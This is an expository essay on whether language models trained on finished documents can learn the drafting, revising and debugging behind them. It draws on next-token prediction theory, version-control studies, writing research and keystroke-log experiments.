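# Finished documents and the thinking, drafting and acting behind them

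## What a document records and what a language model learns from it

Before releasing a journal article or a computer program, an author deletes sentences, moves paragraphs, looks things up, tries approaches that fail and stops to think. The released version, which is usually the one readers see, shows little of this. Large language models learn mostly from finished text, meaning documents in the form their authors released. These models are computer programs that assign probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their answers by choosing one short continuation after another.

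Process records, such as keystroke logs, laboratory notebooks and successive saved versions of a file, preserve some of the steps somebody took to reach a result that a finished document leaves out. What a model can learn from either kind of document depends first on how developers train the model.

### Next-token prediction and imitation

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, puts the usual rate at one to three tokens per word, and illustrates the training task with the words "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy", after which the model should predict "dog". Training repeats this exercise at every position of every document. The model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the loss, the number that training makes as small as it can, depends only on the probability of the token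 that in fact came next:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. If the token at some position is "dog", that position adds about 0.1 to the loss when the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 when it gave 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) averages the same sum over the number of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, since the document supplies the target at each position.

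Imitation learning has its classical applications in self-driving cars and helicopter flight. A demonstrator (the "expert" in the technical literature) performs a task, and the learner tries to reproduce the expert's choices without seeing any reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the task as a series of steps. At step $t$ the expert faces a state $s_t$, for instance the view of the road, and takes an action $a_t$, such as a turn of the wheel. The ordered record of these pairs is a trajectory: what an actor observed and did at each step of a task. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method of imitation, treats every pair as a separate prediction problem. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a method for putting jobs in a good order, uses the standard loss, which apart from averaging is

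$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi$, the policy, is the learner's probability for each action in a given state. The word "expert" promises nothing about quality, since Foster and colleagues allow the demonstrator to be anyone, good or bad at the task.

The two formulas have the same shape, and Foster and colleagues explain when they coincide. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, then each action produces the next state by adding one token to the end, and next-token prediction is a case of behaviour cloning.

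This equivalence rests on the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a document equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The rule holds for any collection of documents, however their authors composed them. So the expert in the equation is a mathematical construction, an imaginary typist who writes from the first word to the last without going back and produces each document as often as the real authors do.

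### The order of words and the order of work

Real authors go back and change what they have written. *Realizing a New Research Agenda for Writing-to-Learn* explains a notation for insertions and deletions with an example text of fifteen words, which begins "I am writing a short text." The writer typed nineteen words to produce it. They added "short" to the first sentence after writing it, and later deleted "probably", "somewhat" and a false start, "I am".

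A writer typed "I am writing a", then "text", and later went back to insert "short" after "a". Training on the finished version raises the probability of "short" immediately after "I am writing a". The model thus learns from a state-action pair that never occurred in the writing, because the rest of the sentence was already there when the writer inserted "short". The same work reports a larger case, a student's answer to a problem about density. He began by admitting that he knew nothing about density, then worked out a solution using proportions. Afterwards he deleted the admission and added a new introductory paragraph, when most of the text that followed it was already written.

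The mismatch can occur without a human author. In *LM-GRASP*, the demonstrator is a local search, which rearranges a complete list of jobs until no small change improves it. Each training pair consists of the jobs up to some point in the final list and the next job, so the pairs contain none of the rearrangements.

A language model can only append tokens, whereas a writer also deletes, inserts, consults sources, runs tests and stops to think. Developers can connect a model to software that carries out commands, so that appended text starts a search or a test and the result joins the context, but the model itself still only adds to the end. The model and the writer also work from different information. *PRISE* (2024), a method for training robots, notes that the state in language modelling is simply the past tokens, whereas a robot has to deal with camera images and a world with its own state.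 A writer is closer to the robot in this respect, since somebody who writes "the second trial failed" may be looking at a printout that no reader of the sentence will ever see.

These differences are the starting point for the claim that a model trained on finished text does not learn how the work was done, but the claim needs further premises.

### Product, acts and thought

Work can leave three kinds of record. The finished product is the result itself. A record of acts preserves what somebody did while producing it, such as keystrokes, saved versions or the commands given to a computer. A record of thought preserves what the person thought, or at least reported thinking. Researchers usually capture thought with a think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what people say while they work on a task. Some researchers collect the report during the writing and others, as *Exploitation and exploration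 in text evolution* (2023) notes, after the writer has finished.

A record of a writer's actions can reveal some of what the finished document hides. *IRIS* (2026), a tool that lets writers browse the history of their own documents, draws on research in which keystroke traces revealed strategies that the finished text did not show, such as student writers' habit of keeping intermediate material in the same file as the final prose. But these actions do not establish what the writer was thinking. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) points out that a writer can review a passage and change nothing, and that the same pause may accompany several different mental processes. A log would show the same forty-second gap whether the writer was weighing an objection or looking for a synonym.

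A record of actions may also be an incomplete trajectory, because a trajectory by definition includes observations. A log of keystrokes and mouse clicks, for example, omits what the writer read in a book open on the desk.

### A bug fix

Programming is a convenient example because programmers already keep histories. When developers finish a piece of work, they usually make a commit, a saved version of the program with a note attached. Git, a widely used system for this, stores with each commit the note, the identity of the version or versions before it, the names and email addresses of the author and the person who committed it, and the times.

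Suppose a user complains that a calendar program shows meetings an hour late after the clocks change. A developer fixes the bug in an afternoon and commits three changed lines.

| What the developer does | Record that could hold it | What the commit keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's report | Acts | Nothing, unless the comment cites the report |
| Opens four files | Acts | Nothing |
| Suspects the code that displays the time | Thought | Nothing |
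| Subtracts an hour in the display code | Acts | Nothing, because the developer takes the edit out again |
| Runs the tests and sees a January meeting come out an hour early | Acts | Nothing |
| Concludes that the program saves a fixed offset from Greenwich instead of a time zone | Thought | Nothing, unless the comment explains it |
| Changes three lines in the saving code | Acts, finished product | The new lines, and by comparison with the previous version the old ones |
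| Runs the tests again, with success | Acts | Nothing |
| Commits | Acts | Names, times, link to the previous version, comment |

A full trajectory of the afternoon would include every row except the suspicion and the conclusion. It would also include the text the developer saw in the complaint, the four files and the output of the failed test. The commit is mainly a finished product, though its link to the previous version records one large act, and a good comment can add a sentence of thought. A long series of commits forms an edit history, which records the process in coarse steps. What models learn from such histories is a separate question.

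Negara, Vakilian and colleagues, in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories*, installed a recorder in the programming environment of 24 Java developers and collected 1,652 hours of work. Thirteen of the developers were students or interns, and 11 were programmers on open-source projects. For the 15 developers whose commits the recorder could observe, 37% of code changes on average never reached a commit, because the developer overwrote or removed them first. In the study's example, a developer sets a number to 4.9 and then to 4.89, and only 4.89 is committed. Of the lost changes, 78% were substantive, and the rest undid earlier edits or switched lines off and on.

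Negara and colleagues counted each addition, deletion or alteration of one element in the program's structure, so a corrected spelling counts as much as an abandoned idea, and the 37% is not a rate of failed attempts. The figure also understates what version control misses, because it covers only edits. Version control does not record test runs, and the study's recorder logged 314,085 runs of individual test cases. The study covered 15 developers using one programming environment, so the exact percentage should not carry much weight elsewhere.

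### Chess scores and court transcripts

A chess score separates acts from thought more cleanly than a draft does. *Article 8* of the international chess federation (FIDE) rules requires both players to record their own moves and their opponent's, and with few exceptions forbids them from writing a move down in advance. The sheet may also include clock times, draw offers, claims and other relevant data, but nothing else. The score therefore lists every move in order but omits the lines that a player calculated and rejected. Clock times, like the pauses in a keystroke log, show how long a player thought but not what the player thought about.

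Chess scores are well suited to imitation learning because the moves so far determine the position on the board, players cannot take moves back, and the score lists moves in the order they were played. A program that learns to predict the next move in a score is therefore learning from choices that players made in that situation. Here the imaginary typist of the equation makes the same choices in the same order as the real author, which was not true of the sentence with the inserted "short". Some scores, however, are partly written after the game. Players short of time may stop recording their moves, and if no complete score exists at the end, they must reconstruct the game on a second board.

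Some kinds of work reveal more of a person's thinking through their actions than others. A chess player has to try out moves mentally, while a writer can try out a sentence on the page and a programmer can try out a fix in the file. A good record of their actions will therefore include part of the writer's and programmer's deliberation, but none of the chess player's.

A court transcript is harder to classify. It records in order what people said aloud at a hearing, including objections and usually even answers that the judge tells the jury to disregard. This makes it a fuller record of acts than most writers leave behind, though it omits the answers a witness considered and rejected, as well as the jury's private deliberations. If a witness explains why she braked late, the transcript is good evidence that she gave this explanation, but it records her thoughts on the road only as she reported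 them months later, in reply to a lawyer's questions. The transcript is also the court reporter's finished product, and it doesn't show how the reporter typed and corrected it.

The division therefore classifies a document only in relation to a particular piece of work. The same pages can be the product of one activity, a record of acts in another, and second-hand testimony about thought in a third. Before calling a training corpus rich or poor in process, one has to specify whose process is meant and what work it was part of.

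### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, most of which use the next-token prediction loss. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Mid-training continues this on selected data, often with more code and mathematics. Post-training uses demonstrations or rewards to turn the model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent that carries out tasks.

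In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of training their models, so the proportions are known. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained them on 100 billion, and then used another 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to accustom them to long documents. The pretraining text includes finished academic articles, which software converted from PDFs into a single stream of plain text in page order. They also added some written-out reasoning to the mid-training mix to prepare the models for post-training.

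Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) found no standard definition of the middle stage, midtraining. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, they define it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised with general data, on a scale between that of pretraining and that of post-training. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

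Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. For each example, training raises the probability of the token that the expert wrote next (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Supervised fine-tuning thus uses the same loss as pretraining, on different data, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly classes both as mainly imitation.

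Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring ones more probable. In the version described in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025), a high score is one above the average for a group of attempts at the same task. The attempts must be well-formed enough to score, and the search agent in *What Broke & Why* had to be fine-tuned on demonstrations before it produced any that were.

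## The argument that imitating finished text misses how the work was done

In *Process vs. Product*, Steve Newman (2023), a programmer who created the online word processor Writely, tried to explain why chatbots were not close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level general intelligence. OpenAI had trained GPT-4, the model behind the most advanced version of ChatGPT at the time, mostly on finished writing and code. Newman thought this prepared it badly for work that people do by exploring and revising. "We don't show them writing and editing, we just show them books," he wrote.

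Newman's main example is a textbook author drafting a chapter from an outline. She notices that the concept she is about to explain depends on an idea she had planned for later. Adding another word to the draft would not help, so she changes the outline. At other times she rereads, looks something up, or adjusts an earlier example to prepare for the current paragraph. Programmers looking for a bug likewise switch between guessing, testing and adding code that prints what the program is doing. Newman supposed that GPT-4 had seen the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots.

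Newman did not number his premises, but the argument comes out roughly as follows:

1. Finished text omits most of the steps by which its authors did the work.
2. Nobody can recover the omitted steps from the finished text.
3. A model that learns by next-token prediction acquires only what its text contains.
4. Complex tasks need those steps.
5. Therefore a model that learns only by predicting finished text will fail at complex tasks.

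His own wording is milder. He allowed that a model can learn some things from finished examples alone, such as the capital of France or the structure of an English sentence, and he called other things very difficult, rather than impossible, to learn that way.

The word "steps" also changes meaning during the argument. In premise 1 it refers to what Conan Doyle in fact did before he released a story. But someone plotting a detective story needs only a method that works, which need not be Conan Doyle's. The conclusion therefore follows only if premise 4 is about having a workable method, and premise 2 then has to mean that finished text reveals no workable method. That is much harder to defend than the claim that the author's own steps are lost.

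### How much text is unfinished

Whether training text omits most of the steps depends on what developers collect, and the web includes a lot of unfinished writing. In a help forum, someone might post an error message, try a command a stranger suggests, and report that it made things worse before somebody else finds the cause. The thread preserves the failed attempt in sequence, along with much of what the participants saw. Mailing lists preserve arguments about a design from before it was settled, and transcripts of live talks include speakers correcting themselves. Tutorials are finished documents, but they give the steps of a procedure in order, usually without the mistakes. Some researchers deliberately publish work in progress. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, is a progress report on an attempt to reproduce an OpenAI model.

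The objection is strongest for programming. Reitz (2025), in *Temporal Code*, argues that language models learned from git histories, commit messages and code review discussions, and so learned how code is written as well as what finished code looks like. How far this is true of a given model depends on which data its developer chose to collect. A developer who downloads only the latest version of each file collects finished text without its history, even if the full history is on the same server. Negara and colleagues found that even the full history lacks many of the changes programmers make.

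A small experiment from March 2026 points the other way. In *LLMs learn what programmers create, not how programmers work*, posted on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, noemit described giving the model Kimi K2.5 a single tool, telling it that the tool worked like a command line, and asking it to guess commands. The model guessed sensible commands but kept putting a colon in front of them, as in ":help". noemit concluded that the model had learned how commands look in documentation, not what people type. The experiment covered only one model, and the colon may have come from the text editor Vim, where people do type a colon before commands, including ":help". In that case, the model had learned real keystrokes but used them in the wrong program.

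The discussion under the post is better evidence than the experiment, but it supports the opposite conclusion. The post gives only a result and a moral. After another user suggested that the colon was due to chance in a single sample, noemit reported making 100 attempts with different prompts and scenarios. Trying to forbid the colon had failed and left most of the commands malformed, but the results became reliable once the prompt treated colons as normal. A model trained on the whole page would therefore be trained on an account of how the experiment went, including the part that did not work, as well as on the post's finished claim.

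Even a small share of such text could be a large amount. If one token in a hundred came from records of work in progress, a figure chosen only for illustration, Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would include 59 billion such tokens. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at the board game Go, started from 30 million moves by human experts, as Newman himself noted. The comparison is loose, because a move is not a token and Go is a narrower subject than everything people do. The supply is also uneven, since people leave many public records of debugging and few of plotting a novel. Most of these records also omit what the participants thought between messages.

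### Inferring a process from its product

Many different processes can produce the same document. One of Newman's examples is the line "3523 * 5573 = 19,633,679". From this line alone, a reader cannot tell whether its author multiplied digit by digit, added 3500 × 5573 and 23 × 5573, or used a calculator.

However, someone learning to multiply doesn't need the author's actual steps. Both written methods give the right answer, and the learner can test a guessed method on other products. People also seem to reach the same results through different mental processes. *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner's philosophical essay on language models as a form of inner speech, reviews a study of people who differ in how much they talk to themselves silently. Those who reported little inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and on verbal working memory tasks, but they did not seem significantly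 worse at switching between tasks or mastering perceptual categories. If people share no single process, a model that infers a different process from the author's may not have missed anything it needs.

Researchers have directly tested whether models can infer usable steps behind a finished document. Success should depend on the kind of work, because a learner needs some idea of how the work is done before it can guess the steps, and it needs a way to tell good guesses from bad ones. Multiplication offers both, but an invented account of how a novelist rebuilt her plot could read well and still describe a way of working that never produces a good novel, and the error would be hard to detect.

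### What good prediction requires

Training on finished text could teach a model to do the work behind it, wherever doing the work is the most efficient way to predict the result. The loss depends only on the tokens on the page, and in that sense a next-token learner acquires only what its text contains. But achieving a low loss can require computation that the text doesn't show. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model that had seen a small fraction of their products and reliably predicted the rest would need some way of multiplying. Some web pages also show a program followed by its output, and a model can hardly predict the output of unfamiliar programs without working out what each line does.

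Only experiments can show whether models respond in this way. Newman reported that GPT-4 failed in ten attempts to multiply 3523 by 5573, and took this as a sign that examples alone do not teach an algorithm. He conceded in a note that the way models divide numbers into tokens puts them at a disadvantage. GPT-4 was also almost certainly trained on step-by-step explanations of long multiplication from schoolbooks and websites, so its failure is poor evidence about procedures that are missing from the text. The failure may have had more to do with GPT-4 answering at once instead of writing out the intermediate steps.

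Program execution makes a cleaner test, because researchers can change the rules systematically, so that a model has to follow the rules it is given and not the ones it already knows. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues paired programs in a cut-down version of the language C with formal rules for what each instruction does. They found that models leaned on regularities from pretraining. This fits a model that predicts well what ordinary programs do but has not acquired the more general skill of carrying out whatever rules it is given. So prediction may force a model to represent some of the steps, but only those that help it predict its training text.

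Buckner gives reasons on both sides. He holds that plain language models can mimic memory, planning or emotion only as far as these appear in recorded language. If a user insults a chatbot, it may answer angrily, but the anger disappears if the insult is deleted from the conversation. He also describes a proposal by Prystawski, Li and Goodman that a model can go beyond its training text by writing out intermediate steps. If one document connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model that writes down B on the way can connect A with C, even though no document does.

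Newman also worried about the loss. It gives every token the same weight, so a model gains as much from matching an author's choice of words as from getting a fact right. He cited a Microsoft researcher's remark that reasoning comes up only once in every twenty or thirty words. This is a reason to expect slow learning, but one in thirty of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens would still be nearly 200 billion tokens.

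### Whether complex work needs steps at all

People write novels and difficult programs by iterating, and this could in principle be a human weakness. In a footnote to the sequel, *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, Newman acknowledged this possibility but was inclined to reject it. He saw plotting a novel as a complex optimisation problem, and thought that such problems can't be solved in one step. This is partly a theoretical claim about computation, which no survey of tasks could settle, but it takes evidence to establish which everyday tasks are problems of this kind.

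In *Process vs. Product*, Newman had already thought it unlikely that a model could read many finished textbooks and then write a new one straight off by matching deep patterns in them. That would mean, he said, that people who spend years on a deep problem end up with a remix of earlier solutions.

Game-playing programs suggest a better objection, that complex work needs steps but not necessarily human ones. AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves, and got 57% of them right, compared with a previous record of 44%. It then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and eventually beat the original. Go is hard enough that a player has to explore possible moves, but the program could find its own way of exploring because every game has a winner. This gives the program a reliable signal of success, which finished novels do not provide.

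### What Newman expected and what followed

The conclusion applies only to models trained on finished text alone. Newman expected developers to add other kinds of training, and discussed two. The first was to record people at work, as Google had done for a coding tool trained on programmers' successive edits. He pointed out that the edits did not show programmers thinking, reading notes or running the program, and he expected imitation to limit a model to roughly human skill. The second was reinforcement learning. He questioned how anyone would grade a million machine-written novels. He also worried that each attempt would provide only one training signal, whereas next-token training provides one per word, and that developers would have to repeat the effort for every skill.

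A reply to noemit suggests that recording people may not be enough. A programmer fine-tuned a small model on about 3,200 training pairs from a month of his own sessions with a coding agent, giving special weight to corrections in which he had explained why the agent was wrong. In his judgement, the model learned to talk exactly like him but not to reason as he had. The explanations were in the data, so missing text cannot account for the failure. However, this is one person's impression of one small model, and 3,200 examples may have been too few.

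Newman had less hope that models could do complex work by reasoning through it in words. A popular method in 2023, used by tools such as Auto-GPT, was to have a model divide a task into steps and do each one separately. He objected that nobody can list the steps of a deep task in advance, and that each step would need long, legalistic instructions of a kind that rarely appears in training text. He allowed that a few more generations of models might manage it, perhaps with relevant examples in training, but he remained "fairly skeptical" and thought that task-specific training would still be necessary.

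OpenAI then released o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's explanation that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think productively this way. According to Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with three of the researchers, o1 backtracks and corrects itself when it has more time to think. Newman was right that models would need additional training to talk themselves through hard problems, but he was too doubtful about their doing so, at least for the kinds of problems o1 could solve.

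Newman's diagnosis of the data held up better than his view of the models. In a later post, he wrote that o1 and AlphaProof, a Google system for mathematical proofs, both relied on training data that showed the path to a solution. People did not have to record their own work to supply all these paths. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Hoogland took it as a sign that the simplest recipe, guess and check, might suffice. The programmer antirez stressed that R1 is still an ordinary next-token model in its architecture. That counts against Newman's description of language models as a side track on the way to general intelligence, though it is compatible with his complaint that they had been trained on the wrong text.

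A model's reasoning can itself become finished text. In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, the writer Gwern suggested that much of the point of o1 was to generate training data for its successor, with the dead ends removed from each successful session. The successor would then be trained on clean solutions, as GPT-4 was, but with more of the intermediate steps left in.

Newman's worry about grading has an answer in formal mathematics, where software can check whether a proof is correct. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how AlphaProof learned to find proofs in Lean, a formal language that allows such checks. The system reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Grading is harder outside formal proofs. Hsu, an OpenAI researcher, told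 Scientific American that reasoning models had been very good at tasks with easily checked answers, whereas answers to people's practical requests may be mostly correct, or correct but badly styled.

Newman also doubted that a GPT-6 or GPT-7 would reasonably count as AGI, a forecast that is hard to score while people disagree about the term. The Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve* describes how by 2026 he was building his own software with AI, including a reading app and a dashboard for his coding agents. The programmer who replied to noemit counted about 32,000 conversation turns in 21 sessions with his coding agent, or about 1,500 a session, with a person correcting the agent along the way. In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion titled *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, one user imagined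 a phantom textbook of all mathematics inside a model's weights, which is close to the pattern-matching scenario that Newman had thought unlikely.

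## Drafting and revision in studies of writers at work

Newman invented his textbook author, but psychologists had been watching real people write since the 1970s. Linda Flower and John R. Hayes, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, asked writers to think aloud while writing, and studied the transcripts alongside the writers' notes and drafts. Teachers at the time often described writing as a series of stages, with planning first, then writing, then rewriting. Flower and Hayes objected that these stages describe how the document grows rather than what its author is doing. At almost any moment, their writers might be planning, composing a sentence or correcting one.

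### Flower and Hayes's model

In Flower and Hayes's 1981 model, a resident writing to her council about a dangerous road crossing draws on two sources. One is the task environment, which consists of the assignment, her readers, and what she has written so far. The other is her long-term memory, which holds what she knows about the crossing and about how letters to councils are usually written.

A writer composing a letter works by planning, translating and reviewing. Planning means recalling facts, putting them in order and setting goals, such as sounding reasonable, and a plan may be no more than a word or a mental picture. Translating means turning the plan into sentences, which have to follow rules of grammar and spelling that don't apply to the plan. When she reviews, she evaluates a plan or a sentence and may change it, either because she set out to reread the letter or because she happened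 to notice something. Any of these processes can interrupt another or take place inside it. If she gets stuck on one sentence, she may plan, draft and judge several versions of it before going on.

A fourth part, the monitor, determines when she moves from one process to another. Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, explained that he and Flower had meant it to represent a difference between people, since some writers do all their planning before they start and others plan as they go. They had not meant it to be the supervisor it looks like in the model's diagram.

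Writers also change their goals as they write. The resident may begin by demanding a lower speed limit, list the accidents to support her case, and notice that they all happened after dark. She now wants a street light, so she deletes the demand and opens the letter with her new request, although she thought of it last.

Hayes went on changing the model for thirty years. He added motivation and working memory, whose omission from the original he called an obvious oversight. In 2001 he and a colleague added transcription, the physical and orthographic work of getting words onto the page. Researchers had assumed that adults did this too automatically for it to matter. But Bourdin and Fayol found that writing in capital letters may burden adults as much as ordinary handwriting burdens children.

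Hayes also removed the monitor, and by 2012 he no longer treated planning and reviewing as separate processes. Writing an outline and revising a paragraph both require a writer to think of ideas, put them into words, write them down and judge them, just as writing a whole document does. On this view an outline is itself a document with a drafting history, and a developer who collected authors' outlines would have additional finished texts from an earlier point in the work.

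### Telling knowledge and transforming it

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who studied children as well as adults, thought that a single model could not cover both beginners and experts. In what they called knowledge telling, a writer takes a cue from the topic, recalls something relevant, writes it down, and uses the topic and the latest sentence to recall the next thing. In knowledge transforming, the writer moves between deciding what to believe about the subject and deciding how to present it to a reader. Trouble with one can raise a question about the other. For example, a resident writing to the council about a dangerous crossing might find that she cannot explain why it is dangerous, and realize that she doesn't know whether speed or darkness is to blame.

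Knowledge telling would be the easier process to reconstruct from finished text, since the order on the page is close to the order in which the writer thought of things. Hayes attempted this with a collection of essays by American schoolchildren in grades 1 to 9. In some essays the topic drifted from one sentence to the next, in others every sentence was about the same thing, and in others the main topic had subtopics. The last pattern became the most common after sixth grade. For each pattern, Hayes wrote a computer program that composed essays of that kind.

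The programs show that the processes Hayes proposed are sufficient to produce such essays, but children may use others. When writing an essay that keeps to one topic, for instance, a child may think of off-topic sentences and reject them, or may never think of them, and the essay would look the same either way. Hayes suggested that think-aloud studies could show whether children propose off-topic sentences, and how often.

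In other studies, college freshmen asked to revise a text mostly corrected spelling and grammar and ignored larger problems such as organisation, whereas experienced writers attended to both. Scardamalia and Bereiter had suggested that young writers lack the skill to coordinate finding a problem with fixing it. Wallace and Hayes suspected that freshmen had the skill but misunderstood what revising involves. They gave students eight minutes of instruction on what experienced writers do when they revise. In a later account, Hayes wrote that the students' revisions improved dramatically, but he did not say by how much.

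These students had presumably read many well-organised texts without learning how to reorganise one. AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, an article published by an American teachers' union, argues more generally that students cannot use good writing as a model because they don't know how its authors produced it. This supports the premise that finished text conceals a workable method, at least from inexperienced readers. However, the remedy was a short explanation of the process, which a textbook could equally have provided, so the students didn't need a recording of anyone writing.

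### What keystroke logs add

Think-aloud studies are slow to run and analyse, so they tend to be small. A keystroke logger, by contrast, is a program that runs unnoticed while somebody types. The logger used for *The KLiCKe Corpus* (2025), by Tian, Crossley and Van Waes, records when the writer presses and releases each key or mouse button, where the cursor is, and what changes in the text. Researchers can use the log to replay the writing of an essay from beginning to end.

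The corpus contains logs from 4,992 adults in the United States, whom the researchers recruited online and gave 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay. On average they wrote actively for 26.4 minutes and pressed 3,365 keys. They also took a typing test, in which they copied a simple sentence at an average of 531 characters a minute. At that speed, 3,365 keystrokes would take a little over six minutes, about a quarter of their active writing time. They did not spend all of the remaining 20 minutes thinking, because people type a familiar sentence faster than a new one. On the other hand, the website displayed a warning after two minutes of inactivity, which probably discouraged long pauses.

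Tian and colleagues compared the logs of 400 of these writers, half of them native speakers of English, with the scores that trained raters gave their essays. Writers of better essays paused for less time, deleted a smaller share of what they typed, and inserted more. The researchers suggest that deletions often correct spelling or grammar where the writer is typing, while insertions, which usually involve moving the cursor back, more often change the meaning. The full statistical model accounted for 59% of the variation in scores. About three-quarters of that 59% came from typing speed and vocabulary, and only 13% of it came from the five measures of pausing and revising, or roughly 8% of the total variation.

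A half-hour essay from memory is also unlike most professional writing. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) logged the writing of ten computer science graduate students for four months while they wrote five research papers in Overleaf, an online editor. The data set contains 61,504 writing actions. The students added 118,960 words and deleted 62,679, or about 53 for every 100 added. Across the five papers, the number deleted per 100 added ranged from 30 to 68.

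Some of the deleted text may only have been moved, since a count like this can include a paragraph that the writer cut and pasted elsewhere. The logs also leave out some co-authors, because for four of the five papers only one of the three or four authors took part in the study.

Annotators classified each action by its apparent purpose, using 15 categories. Composing text made up 57% of the actions, the various kinds of revision about 25%, and planning about 10%. In 57% of working sessions, the writer pursued at least three of these purposes. Projects also did not divide neatly into stages, because writers composed and revised both early and late. Episodes of rewording for clarity rose from 43 in the first third of a project to 99 in the last, while episodes of composing new text stayed almost level, at 221 and 227. Writers even created section headings slightly more often in the last third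 than in the first.

Le and colleagues describe the data as capturing the cognitive process of writing, which is more than a log can show. The annotators inferred each purpose from what changed on the screen, and their agreement on a sample was fairly good, at 0.71 out of 1. The Overleaf log also misses anything the students planned on paper, drafted in another program or decided in conversation, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. The 10% figure for planning is therefore a poor measure of how much the students planned.

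### One correction in the log

An entry that Le and colleagues print from their data shows how much a small edit can hide. "LLMs" are large language models.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | One important expct of studying a LLMs is … |
| Deleted | "expct", "a" |
| Inserted | "aspect" |
| After the edit | One important aspect of studying LLMs is … |

If the paper prints the corrected version, its readers cannot infer:

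- that the writer first misspelled "aspect"
- that there was once an "a" before "LLMs", perhaps left over from a version about a single model
- whether the writer corrected the sentence at once or weeks later
- the time of the correction, which the log puts at just after four in the morning, Greenwich time, on 19 December 2023.

The entry does not show where the "a" came from. The writer may have started with one model in mind or just mistyped.

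In a more consequential example from Le and colleagues, the writer replaces a correlation of 0.78 with one of 0.68. Readers of the later version would not know that a draft had reported a stronger relationship. Someone with the log would know, but could not tell from the edit alone whether the writer had found an error in the analysis, excluded some of the data or copied the number wrongly the first time. The reason for the change would be the valuable part for anyone trying to learn how to do research.

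### Models tested and trained on the logs

Le and colleagues used their data to test whether language models could predict a writer's next move. Each model was given the text before an edit and had to choose which of the 15 purposes the edit would serve. They scored the predictions with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives more weight to common categories. OpenAI's GPT-5, without any training on the logs, scored 0.41. This is no better than always answering "composing text", the most common purpose, which would score about 0.42 if the test data had the same mix of purposes as the whole set.

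Training on the logs helped some models. The scores of BERT and RoBERTa, two small and much older models that classify text, rose from below 0.05 to 0.64. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model that generates text, rose only from 0.12 to 0.13. The task is hard partly because a writer looking at a half-finished paragraph could reasonably do several different things next, and the test counts only one as correct.

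In a second experiment, Le and colleagues had Llama do the editing. They trained a copy on the logs, gave it the abstract of a published paper, and had it choose a purpose and revise the text accordingly, 100 times in a row. The trained copy alternated between composing and revising, much as the students had, and used about ten kinds of edit, compared with about seven for the untrained version. But three human judges found that it carried out its chosen purpose in only 16 of the 100 steps on average, compared with 38 for the untrained version. All three accepted the untrained version's writing as fluent and coherent, and none accepted the trained copy's. In one case, the trained copy's revision of a clause about avoiding information overload became nonsense halfway through.

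So the trained model learned how often writers switch between activities, but not how to make the switches useful. This may be because the logs contain the edits but not the reasons for them, as with the changed correlation. It may also be because the model was small and trained on only five papers, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Whether people can report their thinking

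A keystroke log also omits every sentence that a writer composes and rejects mentally. Hayes notes that in think-aloud studies, people often produce more language than they write down. Transcripts of what they say can supply the missing sentences, but only if people report their thoughts accurately and talking doesn't change how they write. Psychologists have disputed both assumptions.

The best-known criticism of self-reports is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their account, people who are asked why they did something consult their general beliefs about what causes such behaviour and offer a plausible explanation. The explanation is sometimes correct because the belief happens to fit the case, but even then the speaker has not observed the process.

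In one experiment they discuss, by Bem and McConnell, participants wrote an essay against their own opinion on some topic. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so tended to move towards the position they had defended. The researchers then asked them to recall the views they had stated a week earlier. They reported that they had held their new opinion all along, whereas a control group remembered its earlier views accurately. The writers had apparently changed their minds without noticing. If the same happens in ordinary work, an author's later account of how an argument developed may leave out the most important change.

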